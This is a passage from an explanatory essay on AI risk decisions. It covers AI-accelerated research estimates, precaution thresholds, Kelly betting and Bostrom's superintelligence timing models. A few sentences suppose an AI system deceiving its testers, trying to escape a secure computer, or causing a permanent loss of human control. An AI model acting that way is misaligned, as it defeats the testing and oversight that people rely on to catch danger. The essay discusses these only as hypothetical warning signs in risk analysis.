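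IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads 26% of the company's internal AI research and development work, up from less than 1% six months earlier. "Leading" means that the AI does most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervise. To make the estimate, Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks from its internal records into categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the degree of automation. Because a Claude model did the grading, there is reason to distrust the exact percentage, though grading errors alone are unlikely to have produced so large a rise.

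Even if AI does a high share of the work, progress isn't necessarily much faster. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

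These estimates are quite uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders also can't fully check the result, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

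Even so, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) says she thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own safety policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration, roughly a doubling of the earlier pace because of AI. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her simplest extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

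AI would differ from past technologies if its progress no longer depended on the speed of human work. Helping to improve itself would not be enough to set it apart, since engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades. Any research left to people would limit the speedup. Suppose AI speeds up 90% of research tenfold and people do the remaining 10% at the old speed. The total time falls to 0.1 + 0.09, or 19% of what it was, so research goes about 5.3 times as fast. Even if AI did its 90% instantly, research could go only ten times as fast, unless AI could do the remaining 10% too.

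The evidence on this point still favours Narayanan. The speedup comes mainly from AI helping researchers, as Globaia explains in its summary of METR's findings, and AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. Kapoor and colleagues asked frontier AI agents to carry out open-ended research, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. The team plans to repeat the test as models improve. But the test can't rule out a large acceleration, because AI could speed up a laboratory's work without being able to write a good paper unaided.

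The figures don't amount to the discontinuity that Narayanan described, but they should lead people to think it could happen sooner than they had expected, especially since the speedup surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration.

The comparison with past technology also suits some decisions better than others. Hospitals and courts will probably adopt AI slowly however quickly laboratories improve it, so electricity may remain a good guide to AI's effect on jobs. It is a much poorer guide to whether a laboratory should start its next training run, because the new model can speed up the laboratory's own research before any customer uses it.

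### Using several classes at once

Elmore uses different reference classes for different questions. She would predict what AI will be able to do from other machine-learning models, and possibly the mammalian brain, and would make some other forecasts from case studies of similar regulations. No single class is good enough for estimating the probability of catastrophe, so it makes sense to use several and state how much weight each one gets.

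The two people in the table agree on the chance of catastrophe if AI turns out to resemble each class, but disagree on how likely AI is to resemble each one. All the numbers are invented.

| If AI resembles | Chance of catastrophe | First person's weight | Second person's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general-purpose technology | 1% | 90% | 50% |
| A weapon of mass destruction | 10% | 8% | 20% |
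| A more capable species | 50% | 2% | 30% |
| **Weighted average** | | **2.7%** | **17.5%** |

The first person is nearly certain that AI is an ordinary general-purpose technology. But the 2% weight on a more capable species contributes 1 percentage point to the total, slightly more than the 90% weight on the ordinary class. Raising the 2% to 5% and lowering the 90% to 87% would bring the total to about 4.2%. So even someone who finds the comparison with a new species far-fetched needs to estimate its probability carefully.

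Specific evidence can then change the weights. Suppose both people decide that the recent growth in AI's share of AI research was twice as likely if AI resembles a more capable species than if it doesn't. They should double the weight on that class and rescale all three to add up to 100%. The first person's estimate rises to about 3.6% and the second's to 25%. The factor of two is a judgement that others can dispute, and anyone who already considered Anthropic's figures when choosing the original weights should not count them again.

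Evidence can also change the estimate for a single class. If researchers found a reliable way to detect when a model is lying, even someone who still thought AI resembled a new species would have good reason to lower the 50% in the table.

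## When a rare loss outweighs a good record

Suppose Hanson is right about history, and letting a big change go ahead has turned out well 999 times in 1,000. Letting the next one go ahead without examining it could still be a mistake, depending on how much harm the one bad case does and whether anyone could have predicted it.

### The queen's volcano

Scott Alexander has written several stories about what he calls heuristics that almost always work. In one, a queen rules an island whose volcano has a 1-in-1,000 chance of erupting each year. An eruption has faint warning signs, such as a change in the colour of the lava, so she founds a society of experts to watch for them. Some honestly try to read the signs. The others belong to a cult that secretly consults a rock with the words "THE VOLCANO IS NOT ERUPTING" on it.

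Now and then an honest expert warns of an eruption and none comes. The queen punishes that expert and promotes the cultists, who were confident that the volcano wouldn't erupt. After five hundred years every adviser is a cultist. When the lava changes colour and the earth shakes, the advisers check their rock again, and the volcano erupts and kills everyone.

The cultists are right in 99.9% of years. The chance that the volcano stays quiet for 500 years is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%, so even a perfect record over five centuries doesn't show that an adviser knows anything about volcanoes.

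Alexander also worries about false confidence. Someone who is 99.9% sure that nothing will happen may become 99.999% sure after hearing several experts agree. But if the experts only applied the rule that nothing ever happens, the listener has learned nothing new. Similarly, if ten commentators all expect AI to turn out well because technology usually does, they have made only one argument.

### When a warning is worth acting on

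If people ignore a warning, they lose *P* × *L* on average, where *P* is the probability of the disaster and *L* is the loss that acting would avert. If they act, they pay the cost *C* whether or not the disaster comes. They should therefore act when

*P* > *C*/*L*.

Suppose evacuating the island costs 1 and averts a loss of 100 if the volcano erupts. Evacuating is then worthwhile only if the chance of an eruption is above 1%. The base rate is 0.1%, a tenth of that, so the islanders shouldn't leave every year merely because they live near a volcano, and the cultists' advice is good in an ordinary year.

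Then the lava changes colour. If this change is 20 times more likely before an eruption than in an ordinary year, the odds of an eruption rise from 1:999 to 20:999, or a probability of about 2%. Staying now carries an expected loss of about 2, compared with 1 for leaving, so the islanders should leave, even though there is a 98% chance that the volcano won't erupt.

The table compares three policies over an average 1,000 years, assuming that the lava changes colour before every eruption and in 5% of other years.

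| Policy | Wrong forecasts | Evacuations | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never evacuate | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| Evacuate when the lava changes | 50 | 51 | 51 |
| Evacuate every year | 999 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The experts who watch the lava are wrong 50 times as often as the cultists, but they do the island about half as much harm. A queen who promotes advisers for accuracy will therefore promote the cultists.

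Volcanologists have calculated such thresholds for real cities. In *Principles of volcanic risk metrics*, Marzocchi and Woo (2009) put the threshold for evacuating the area around Vesuvius at about 10%. They estimated that a three-month evacuation would cost about €8,000 per person, or 1% of the roughly €800,000 that the Italian authorities were willing to pay to save a life. But only about one evacuee in ten would owe their life to the evacuation, so the threshold is ten times higher. Even 10% is a low level of confidence for a scientist. Marzocchi and Woo think volcanologists tend to wait too long because they don't want to be blamed for a false alarm.

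The threshold for evacuating depends heavily on the inputs. For Auckland, which is built on a volcanic field, *Cost-benefit analysis for evacuation decision-support* gives thresholds from about 0.3% to 2%, depending on how long people stay away and the value assigned to a life.

False alarms also make people stop listening. Roulston and Smith, in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, priced the villagers' wasted hour at $60 and the sheep at $600. On those figures, the boy should have shouted whenever he thought the chance of a wolf was above 10%, and up to 90% of his alarms could have been false. The villagers gave up on him after two or three false alarms. Roulston and Smith then modelled a public that complies less as false alarms become more common. In their simplest version, where acting costs very little compared with the possible loss, the best threshold for warning rises to about 58%,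 close to the 60% that Britain's severe weather service was using for early warnings.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, worried in *Should GPT exist?* (2023) that if people called every rude or mistaken chatbot a dangerous failure, the public would quickly learn to dismiss AI safety. This is a good reason to save the loudest warnings for the largest dangers, but a weaker reason for a laboratory's board to ignore a 2% risk in private, since the board can act without persuading the public.

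### What the rock is good for

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Rock is Strong*, replied that Alexander had underrated the rock. Another of Alexander's stories is about a doctor who tells every patient that it's nothing and misses two or three serious illnesses in her career. Mowshowitz estimated that she might see 160,000 patients. If she missed three cancers, and treatment could have helped in two of the cases, she would have had to investigate 80,000 people for each one she helped. The needless tests and treatments might well have done more harm than missing the cancers did. He also pointed out that she differs from a rock because she would notice obvious symptoms, such as a giant growth on a patient's nose.

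Mowshowitz made a similar defence of a weatherman who never predicts hurricanes. If the other forecasters' warnings are so poor that a hurricane follows only 2% of them, merchants may do better to keep sailing. This is consistent with evacuating the island at a 2% chance, because cancelling voyages at those odds makes sense only if the loss from a hurricane is at least 50 times the loss from cancelling. He accepts that the calculation looks very different if the hurricane stands for an unsafe AI that kills everyone.

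In the volcano case, he blamed the queen, who had asked for warnings and then punished people for giving them. He thought she should have tracked how often alarms ought to occur and become suspicious when too many years passed without one. In the table, the lava changes about once every 20 years, so if the experts were really looking, the chance of a century without an alarm would be less than 1%. The same check could apply to an AI company's safety reviewers. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is at least some evidence that its reviewers sometimes object.

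Mowshowitz's points are mostly compatible with Alexander's. A rule that is nearly always right is a good starting point, and people should keep following it when the evidence for an exception is weak or the precaution is burdensome. The rule becomes dangerous when people stop collecting evidence that could reveal an exception.

### Probably good and still too risky

The threshold explains how someone can expect AI to go well and still oppose building it now, like the reader of Elmore's essay who thought a 10% risk of catastrophe was too high.

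Suppose AI has a 90% chance of going well, with a gain of *G*, and a 10% chance of going badly, with a loss of *L*, both measured against a world without advanced AI. Building it has a positive expected value only if 0.9 × *G* exceeds 0.1 × *L*, so the gain has to be more than a ninth as large as the loss. People who would give up an amazing future to avoid even a small chance of extinction will say the gain is too small, while others, who think of the diseases AI might cure and the people it might make rich, will say it is easily large enough.

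They could still agree about a delay. If waiting would cut the risk from 10% to 5%, it would be worth 5% of the difference between the good outcome and the catastrophe, or 0.05 × (*G* + *L*). An optimist about AI has a large *G*, which also makes the safer path more valuable, so the optimist should want the delay too if the loss from waiting is smaller than this amount. But believing that AI is probably good doesn't settle whether a delay would actually halve the risk.

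### Never bet everything

Aaronson's main historical example in *Should GPT exist?* was the campaign against nuclear power. He thought the campaign had done great harm. Alexander agreed, and said much the same about restrictions on housing and medical research, but in *Kelly Bets On Civilization* he tried to explain why he wanted to treat AI differently.

Alexander first answered that people may look at the particular case. If Osama bin Laden were opening a laboratory to make a supervirus, people could stop him even though past fears of progress were exaggerated. But Alexander realised that the opponents of every technology have some story about why it is special, so he added an argument from gambling.

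You have $1,000, and once a day you may bet as much as you like, at double or nothing, on a coin flip that you guess right 75% of the time. Each dollar you bet becomes $1.50 on average, so you maximize your average winnings by betting everything every day. After five days you would have about $7,600 on average, but a 76% chance of having nothing. After 50 days you would almost certainly be broke, and the enormous average would come from the roughly one in 1.8 million chance that you had won every time.

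John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, described a better strategy in 1956. Suppose you always bet a fraction *f* of your money. A win multiplies it by 1 + *f* and a loss by 1 − *f*. If you win a share *p* of the bets, the logarithm of your money grows each day by an average of

*g* = *p* ln(1 + *f*) + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*).

This is highest when its slope is zero, which happens when *p*/(1 + *f*) = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*). Solving for *f* gives *f* = 2*p* − 1. With a 75% chance of winning, the best bet is half your money each time.

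| Share bet each day | Growth of the average | Typical long-run growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% a day | 4.6% a day |
| 50% | 25% a day | 14% a day |
| 90% | 45% a day | −9% a day |
| 100% | 50% a day | Ruin |

Few people work this out for themselves. Haghani and Dewey (2017), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, gave 61 people $25 each to bet on a coin and told them it would land heads 60% of the time. Most were students of economics or finance, or young finance professionals. The formula gives a bet of 20% of the player's money on each flip, but 18 players bet everything on a single flip at some point, and 28% of all players went bust.

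Alexander thinks science and technology are excellent bets, and that society should keep taking them as long as each one risks much less than everything. In his view, a technology that could destroy the world risks everything. If people tried ten technologies like nuclear power, each with an even chance of going badly, some people would die in accidents and the rest would live in abundance. If they tried ten like AI at the same odds, the chance of surviving them all would be 1 in 1,024.

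The result depends heavily on those odds. If each of the ten had a 2% chance of killing everyone, humanity would have about an 82% chance of surviving them all. The general point holds at any odds, though, because nine successes can make up for a failed reactor but not for extinction.

Some of Alexander's readers thought the formula supported the opposite conclusion. One argued that AI research is many projects rather than a single bet, so people should do some of it, see how it goes and then do more. That is sensible as long as no single project can lose everything, and it is close to what supporters of pacing want. Another reader objected that a gambler can avoid the risk by leaving the casino, but if a laboratory declines to bet, a rival may still take the risk for everyone.

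### The argument without logarithms

Kelly's formula maximises the expected logarithm of your money, so it suits someone with logarithmic utility, for whom each doubling of wealth is worth the same amount. Abram Demski argues in *Kelly is just about logarithmic utility* that nearly every case for the formula relies on this assumption. He also shows that repetition is not the reason to hold money back, though many people think it is. When bets are independent, the expected result of two of them is the product of their separate expected results. Someone who values every dollar equally should therefore bet everything on every favourable flip, however many there are.

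The economist Paul Samuelson made similar objections for decades. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, accepts them in theory but defends the Kelly formula as a practical tool. The formula isn't especially cautious. In one of Ziemba's simulations, a bettor who followed it through 700 favourable bets turned $1,000 into $18 in the worst of 1,000 runs. Demski calls it a decent rule of thumb, because people's utility from money seems to be roughly logarithmic.

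The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so someone who applied logarithmic utility strictly to human survival would refuse any risk of extinction, however small the risk or large the prize. Alexander doesn't accept that. He says the first vaccination carried a minuscule chance of creating a pathogen that killed everybody, and he is glad people tried it. So he isn't really relying on Kelly's formula, and he needs another way to decide which risks of extinction are too large.

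Part of his argument holds without logarithms, as long as the possible gains have a limit. Haghani and Dewey capped their players' winnings at $250. Someone who bet everything each time would need four wins in a row to reach the cap. The chance of that is 13%, so the expected payout is about $32. Someone who bet between 10% and 20% of their money each time would reach the cap about 95% of the time, for an expected payout of just under $240. Even a player who cares only about the average number of dollars should bet cautiously in this game, because there is enough time to reach the cap slowly and no way to win more than that.

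If there is a limit to how good the future can be, and humanity can get close to it by a slower and safer route, then racing there risks a lot for little gain. This argument won't persuade people who think the value of the future has no limit, or who doubt that a safer route exists. Aaronson partly shares the second doubt. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he put the chance that the AI race plays a central part in human extinction at about 2%, but he thought it at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity. He thought giving up AI also risks everything, so he favoured going ahead with extreme caution.

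### Losses that nobody can undo

A harm is irreversible if no one can undo it later. Ordinary technologies often cause such harm. Leaded petrol poisoned people who never recovered, and patients die waiting for new drugs. But society as a whole mostly recovered from leaded petrol and from CFCs, the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer. People noticed the damage, restricted the products and switched to alternatives.

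An irreversible loss matters most when it also takes away people's ability to respond to later problems. Extinction would leave no one to notice or correct the mistake. A permanent loss of control to AI would be nearly as bad in this respect, since people might survive to see the mistake but be unable to fix it.

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, call this kind of loss ruin. They compare it to an absorbing barrier, a point that a process can reach but never leave. They warn that small risks of ruin add up if people keep taking them. Someone who takes a 1-in-10,000 risk 10,000 times has a 63% chance of ruin. If each new generation of AI models had a 1% chance of ending in catastrophe, the chance over fifty generations would be about 40%, even if each release looked worth the risk on its own.

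Taleb and colleagues go further and say that anyone who keeps taking such risks is certain to be ruined eventually. That is true only if the risks don't shrink quickly enough. If the risk started at 1% and halved with each generation, the total risk would never exceed 2%.

They also treat ruin as an infinite loss, because it lasts forever. Multiplying infinity by any probability above zero gives infinity, so they conclude that no finite benefit can justify the risk. But a pause also has some chance of ending in extinction, so Sunstein's objection applies again. With infinite expected losses on both sides, the calculation can't distinguish a 10% risk from a one-in-a-billion risk. Treating extinction as an extremely large but finite loss is better, because people can then prefer the option that makes it less likely.

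### Anyone can claim enormous stakes

Treating the loss as finite doesn't remove the main objection to "high stakes" as an override condition, which is that it exposes a whole society to Pascal's mugging. As *L* grows, the threshold *C*/*L* falls towards zero. If extinction would kill eight billion people, and a precaution does as much harm as 1,000 deaths, the precaution is worth taking whenever it lowers the risk of extinction by more than one in eight million. Counting future generations makes the threshold far lower. Somebody could have demanded a halt to radio because the signals might attract hostile aliens, and it would have been hard to prove that the chance was below one in eight million.

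One proposal is to ignore any probability below some cutoff. Demski notes that this would avoid many philosophical problems like Pascal's Wager, but he calls it "a hack". It also fails if people apply it to each decision separately, because a company could divide a large risk into many small ones that each fall below the cutoff. A sensible cutoff would have to apply to the combined risk of a whole research programme.

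Another option is to cap how much any outcome can count. Bernoulli did this in the eighteenth century for a game whose prize doubles with every coin toss and whose expected value is infinite. As *Using the Kelly Criterion for Investing* explains, he treated all prizes above roughly ten million as equally good, which reduced the game's value to 13. A cap on *L* would keep the threshold above zero. But Bernoulli chose his cap arbitrarily, and a cap on the value of human survival would be at least as hard to defend.

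Taleb and colleagues would instead restrict the precautionary principle to harm that could spread worldwide and be permanent, and use ordinary cost-benefit analysis for everything else. Applying this test still takes a lot of judgement. They concluded that genetically modified crops meet it and should face severe limits, while nuclear power is comparatively safe. Anyone who thinks the delay to genetically modified Golden Rice led to deaths will wonder whether their test still applies the precautionary principle too broadly.

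A stricter limit would require evidence of actual harm. Aaronson suggested in early 2023 that curiosity should outweigh fear until chatbots had done at least a tiny fraction of the harm that people accept from cars and toasters. That is a good test for harms that start small, but it can't work for ruin, because the first clear evidence might be the catastrophe itself. The islanders had better evidence, because the lava changed colour before anybody died. An AI system deceiving its testers or trying to escape a secure computer could be a similar early warning.

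GiveWell's method of weighing a claim against a prior also helps, because a stranger's unsupported story should barely change the probability. Together, this method and the demand for some warning sign let us dismiss worries about the radio and the aliens fairly easily. They don't let us dismiss worries about AI, because most people arguing about it give probabilities of a few per cent or more. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a billion can fairly complain about Pascal's mugging, but has to defend that number, and the good record of past technology can't establish a probability that small.

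## What a specific calculation for AI looks like

Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at a few per cent or more still has to compare that risk with AI's possible benefits and with what waiting would achieve. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes one of the most detailed attempts at this in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he argued that reducing the risk of extinction should be humanity's main moral priority. In the 2026 paper, he asks the narrower question of when people alive today should want superintelligence launched if they care only about how long and how well they will live.

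He thinks the usual comparison with Russian roulette is wrong, because a person who declines to play is safe. He prefers the example of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering an operation that may kill them today, but who will eventually die of the disease without it. Some people say that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence. He answers that, because about 170,000 people die every day, one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

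### Launch now or never

The simplest model has two options. Without superintelligence, people have 40 years left on average, which is roughly global life expectancy minus the median age. With it, Bostrom assumes that medicine could keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%. At that rate the average person would live another 1,400 years. If the launch kills everybody with probability *p*, it raises life expectancy when

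(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40,

and this is true whenever *p* is below about 97%.

The 97% comes almost entirely from the assumption that a good outcome makes life 35 times as long. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the same calculation would give a limit of 33%. In a reply to a commenter, Bostrom said that calling a 97% risk acceptable could be "highly misleading", because the model covers only the effect on life expectancy and leaves out a great deal.

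It also leaves out the most obvious alternative, which is to launch later. Few supporters of a pause want people to go without superintelligence forever, so it is more useful to compare launching now with launching later.

### Why fast and slow safety progress both favour an early launch

In the second model, everyone has a 2.5% chance of dying each year before the launch, and safety research cuts the risk of catastrophe by a fixed percentage each year.

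Suppose a launch has a 50% risk of going badly, and research cuts that risk by a tenth each year. Waiting one year lowers the risk to 45%, so the chance of a good launch rises by 5 percentage points. But a person has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year. They lose a very long life only if the launch would have gone well, so the loss is about half of 2.5, or 1.25 points. The gain is larger, so waiting is clearly better. As the risk falls, each further year of research reduces it by less, and the best time to launch is when the gain from another year has shrunk to the size of the loss.

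If *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, *m*₁ the rate after it, and *r* the rate of safety progress, Bostrom's formula implies that people should launch once the risk has fallen to

*p** = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*).

For a yearly cut of *g*, *r* is −ln(1 − *g*), so a 10% cut gives an *r* of about 0.105. The second column below follows from this formula, and the waiting times come from Bostrom's tables.

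| Yearly cut in the risk | Launch once the risk is below | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

If the risk starts at 50% and research cuts it by only 1% a year, waiting a year gains half a percentage point and loses 1.25, so it isn't worth it despite the high risk. If research cuts the risk by 90% a year, waiting is extremely worthwhile at first, but after two years little risk is left to remove. Long waits make sense at rates between these, where research reduces risk fast enough to justify the delay but takes a long time to finish.

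But the early launch carries a risk of about 1% when progress is fast and 50% when it is slow. People accept the 50% risk because most of them would be dead before research lowered it much. Someone who thinks alignment research is hopeless could therefore use this model to argue for launching immediately, though most people who think so want roughly the opposite.

### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

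Bostrom then adds three assumptions about what people value. Each row of the table keeps the assumptions in the rows above it. The first column of numbers shows the highest risk worth taking if the only alternative is never to launch. Bostrom gives only the 97% figure himself, and the other three follow from his assumptions.

| Assumption added | Limit for launching now rather than never | Wait: 20% risk, 10% yearly cut | Wait: 50% risk, 1% yearly cut | Wait: 50% risk, 10% yearly cut | Wait: 50% risk, 50% yearly cut |
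|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 97% | 8 months | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 3% yearly discount | 44% | 2.6 years | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | 72% | None | None | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| Risk aversion | 61% | 1.1 years | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

A discount rate of 3% means that people care about half as much about a year of life 23 years from now as about this year. Bostrom intends this as pure impatience, since the model already counts the chance of dying in the meantime. At this rate, an expected 1,400 years is worth about 33 undiscounted years, and an expected 40 years is worth about 18. Discounting therefore reduces the value of life with superintelligence from 35 times the value of life without it to less than twice, so people should be far less willing to risk the life they already have.

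Discounting also makes the 1,400-year figure matter much less. One commenter complained that the figure was arbitrary and that using a million or a billion years instead would lead to a recommendation to launch immediately in almost every case. Bostrom agreed that the choice was somewhat arbitrary but said the objection doesn't apply to his later models. He is right, because at a 3% discount rate even an endless life is worth only 33.3 years, compared with 32.6 for a life of 1,400 years.

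If life after the launch is also twice as good, the benefit of a successful launch doubles and people should launch sooner. But a larger benefit also makes it more valuable to reduce the risk first. As a result, when research cuts the risk by 10% a year, even an infinitely good future wouldn't justify launching immediately if the risk were above about 34%.

The last assumption is risk aversion. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. Bostrom therefore assumes that *x* years (after the adjustments above) are worth *x*^0.74, an exponent he takes from research in health economics. Doubling a life then makes it about 1.7 times as valuable, and the best launch dates move later again.

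The waits in the last column hardly change, because safety research that productive is worth waiting for under any of these assumptions. With a 1% yearly cut, the wait goes from zero to 29 years, back to zero, and then to about four years. Anyone who expects slow progress on safety should therefore be very wary of quoting a single date from this paper.

Even with risk aversion, a lot of danger remains at the recommended launch time. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the recommended wait is more than eight years, and launching then still carries about a one in five chance that everybody dies.

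### Hurry, then pause

Safety research will probably progress unevenly. Like Belrose, Bostrom thinks researchers can learn much more once they have the real system to study. In this case, that system is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI about as capable as people at most mental work. Researchers might also use it to help with the research. He expects rapid progress at that point, then slower progress as researchers run out of easier problems.

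In one of his scenarios, AGI arrives in five years, and research cuts the risk by 10% a year until then. For the next 0.3 years it cuts the risk at a rate of 70% a year, for one year after that at 25%, for five more years at 10%, and from then on at 2%. If launching today would carry a 50% risk, the schedule implies these risks:

| Time | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Today | 50% |
| AGI first exists | 29.5% |
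| After a pause of 0.3 years | 20.6% |
| After a pause of 1.3 years | 15.4% |
| After a pause of 2.3 years | 13.9% |

With the same discounting and risk aversion as before, the best pause lasts 1.3 years. The first few months remove almost nine percentage points of risk, and the year after that removes about five. The next year would remove only 1.5, too little to outweigh the deaths and postponed benefits. If the initial risk is 20%, the best pause lasts less than four months, and at 80% it lasts three years.

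Bostrom also calculates what people should do if they could make AGI arrive sooner. In the 50% case, they should build it immediately and then pause for about four years, which is the reasoning behind his slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth". They would launch more than two years earlier than if AGI had arrived on schedule, but the risk at launch would be about 19.5% rather than 15.4%. The slogan therefore recommends accepting more risk to get the benefits sooner, and is not advice about safety.

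Hurrying also makes sense only if the pause happens. Bostrom himself notes that the leading company is only a few months ahead, and a company with a three-month lead can't safely promise to hold back for four years.

The burst of progress is also an assumption. Researchers plausibly learn more from the real system than from weaker ones, but nobody has measured how much more. A system that deceived its testers could also make the first months much less productive than the schedule suggests.

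### When AI offers wealth instead of years

The economist Charles Jones studied a similar gamble in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). As Bostrom summarises the model, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. How long the planner should run it depends heavily on how quickly extra wealth loses its value as people get richer.

A simple version shows why. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. The planner can stop at any time and keep the wealth. At the start, a year of life is worth six times what a person consumes in it. If *c* is consumption (starting at 1) and *u*(*c*) is the value of a year of life at that level, running the AI a little longer is worthwhile as long as

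0.10 × *c* × *u*′(*c*) > 0.01 × *u*(*c*).

The left side is the benefit of being richer. The right side is the expected loss from extinction, which grows as life gets better because people then have more to lose.

| Value of a year of life | Time to run the AI | Final consumption | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + ln *c* (logarithmic) | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 7 − 1/*c* (more sharply curved) | 4.5 years | 1.6 times | 4.4% |
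| 6.5 − 1/(2*c*²) (sharper still) | 2.4 years | 1.3 times | 2.4% |

Two planners could agree on every fact about AI, yet one would accept a one in three chance of extinction and the other only about one in 40, because they value wealth differently. The first uses logarithmic utility, which puts no upper limit on the benefits of growth. Under the second planner's formula, even unlimited wealth could raise the value of a year of life only from 6 to 7, so that planner shouldn't accept more than a 14% risk of extinction.

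Jones also found that the tolerable risk rises greatly if AI lowers death rates as well. This makes sense because a person who already has everything money can buy may still want another healthy decade. The difference between gaining wealth and gaining years of life also explains much of the gap between the cautious rows of this table and Bostrom's results. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence mainly gives people more life, and that their risk aversion over length of life is milder than even a logarithmic curve implies. Jones's analysis is more relevant for a reader who doubts that AI will cure ageing but thinks it will make everyone rich.

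In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones considered spending rather than timing. A standard approach starts with what people pay to avoid other risks of death. Suppose Americans value a life at $10 million, which is within the range US agencies use. Removing a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US GDP per person. Spending 1% of national income on safety for ten years would cost roughly $9,000 per person, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.09 percentage points.

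This calculation counts only the lives of people who already exist and requires no delay, so someone who wants AI as soon as possible could easily accept it. The main doubt is whether the money would achieve even that small reduction, since spending more on safety research doesn't guarantee better research.

### Whether future generations count

Bostrom's calculation takes a person-affecting view. Put as a slogan, this view holds that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone (Arrhenius 2009, *Can the Person Affecting Restriction Solve the Problems in Population Ethics?*). If humanity dies out, the people who would have lived later never exist, so on this view extinction isn't worse for them. An impersonal view also counts the loss of their lives. Arrhenius grants that the person-affecting idea has strong intuitive appeal but notes that it has also been severely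 criticized.

Bostrom used to be known for the impersonal view. In 2003 he showed that even very long delays to technology can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely, because there could be so many future people. He told commenters that he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct or as his all-things-considered view. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, and that working out what each part implies is useful.

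The formula from the second model shows roughly how much this matters. If only humanity's long-run survival counts, the relevant danger of waiting is that something other than AI destroys humanity first, rather than that individuals die. If *h* is the yearly chance of such a catastrophe and *r* is the yearly rate at which research cuts the risk from AI, the best time to launch is when that risk has fallen to *h* ÷ (*h* + *r*). Suppose *h* is 0.1%, *r* is 10%, and the risk from AI starts at 20%. People should wait 29 years, until the risk is below 1%. On the person-affecting view, with the same assumptions, they should wait eight months.

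Not every impersonal calculation favors a long delay. If Scott Alexander's gloomy guess about a century without advanced AI meant a 50% chance of extinction, *h* would be about 0.7% and the best wait would be 11 years. *How do AI timelines affect existential risk* concludes that delay tends to lower the total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all the others combined, and otherwise tends to raise it.

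Matthew Barnett rejects extending the calculation to future generations. He thinks nobody can predict such distant effects well enough for them to outweigh the interests of the billions of people alive today, who would lose years of medical progress if AI were delayed. Commenters on Bostrom's paper also object on moral grounds that giving full weight to more than 10²³ possible future people makes everyone now living negligible in the calculation.

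The point about prediction is a good reason to distrust most claims about the far future, such as what a particular tax will do to people in the year 5000. It is weaker for extinction, because if everyone is dead, we know there will be no humans in the year 5000. But Barnett also counts the lives of digital people, so the disagreement is partly about whether they would be worthy successors.

People can also give future generations some weight without making them the only concern. One commenter reran Bostrom's second model assuming people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the launch moved from eight months to 11 years, and those who made the sacrifice could still expect to live about 1,000 years. Every launch date in the table became at least four years later.

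The method is crude because it assumes that people make the whole sacrifice even when safety research achieves nothing and the extra waiting is pointless. But where research does make progress, the method shows that the early dates depend on people caring almost nothing about their descendants. In the 20% case, waiting 11 years would reduce the risk to about 6%.

The same commenter gave another example of what the person-affecting view leaves out. In the now-or-never model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is exactly as good as killing 97% of people for certain and giving the rest very long lives. Nearly everyone would call the second option monstrous, but anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the first is worse, because it will probably leave no survivors to have children.

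Bostrom replied that there may be moral reasons to distinguish killing people by lottery from letting technology proceed, even if the expected results are the same. He added that some people object to very unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. Both replies are reasonable, but they rely on values his model doesn't include.

### Consent, unequal benefits and ordinary medicine

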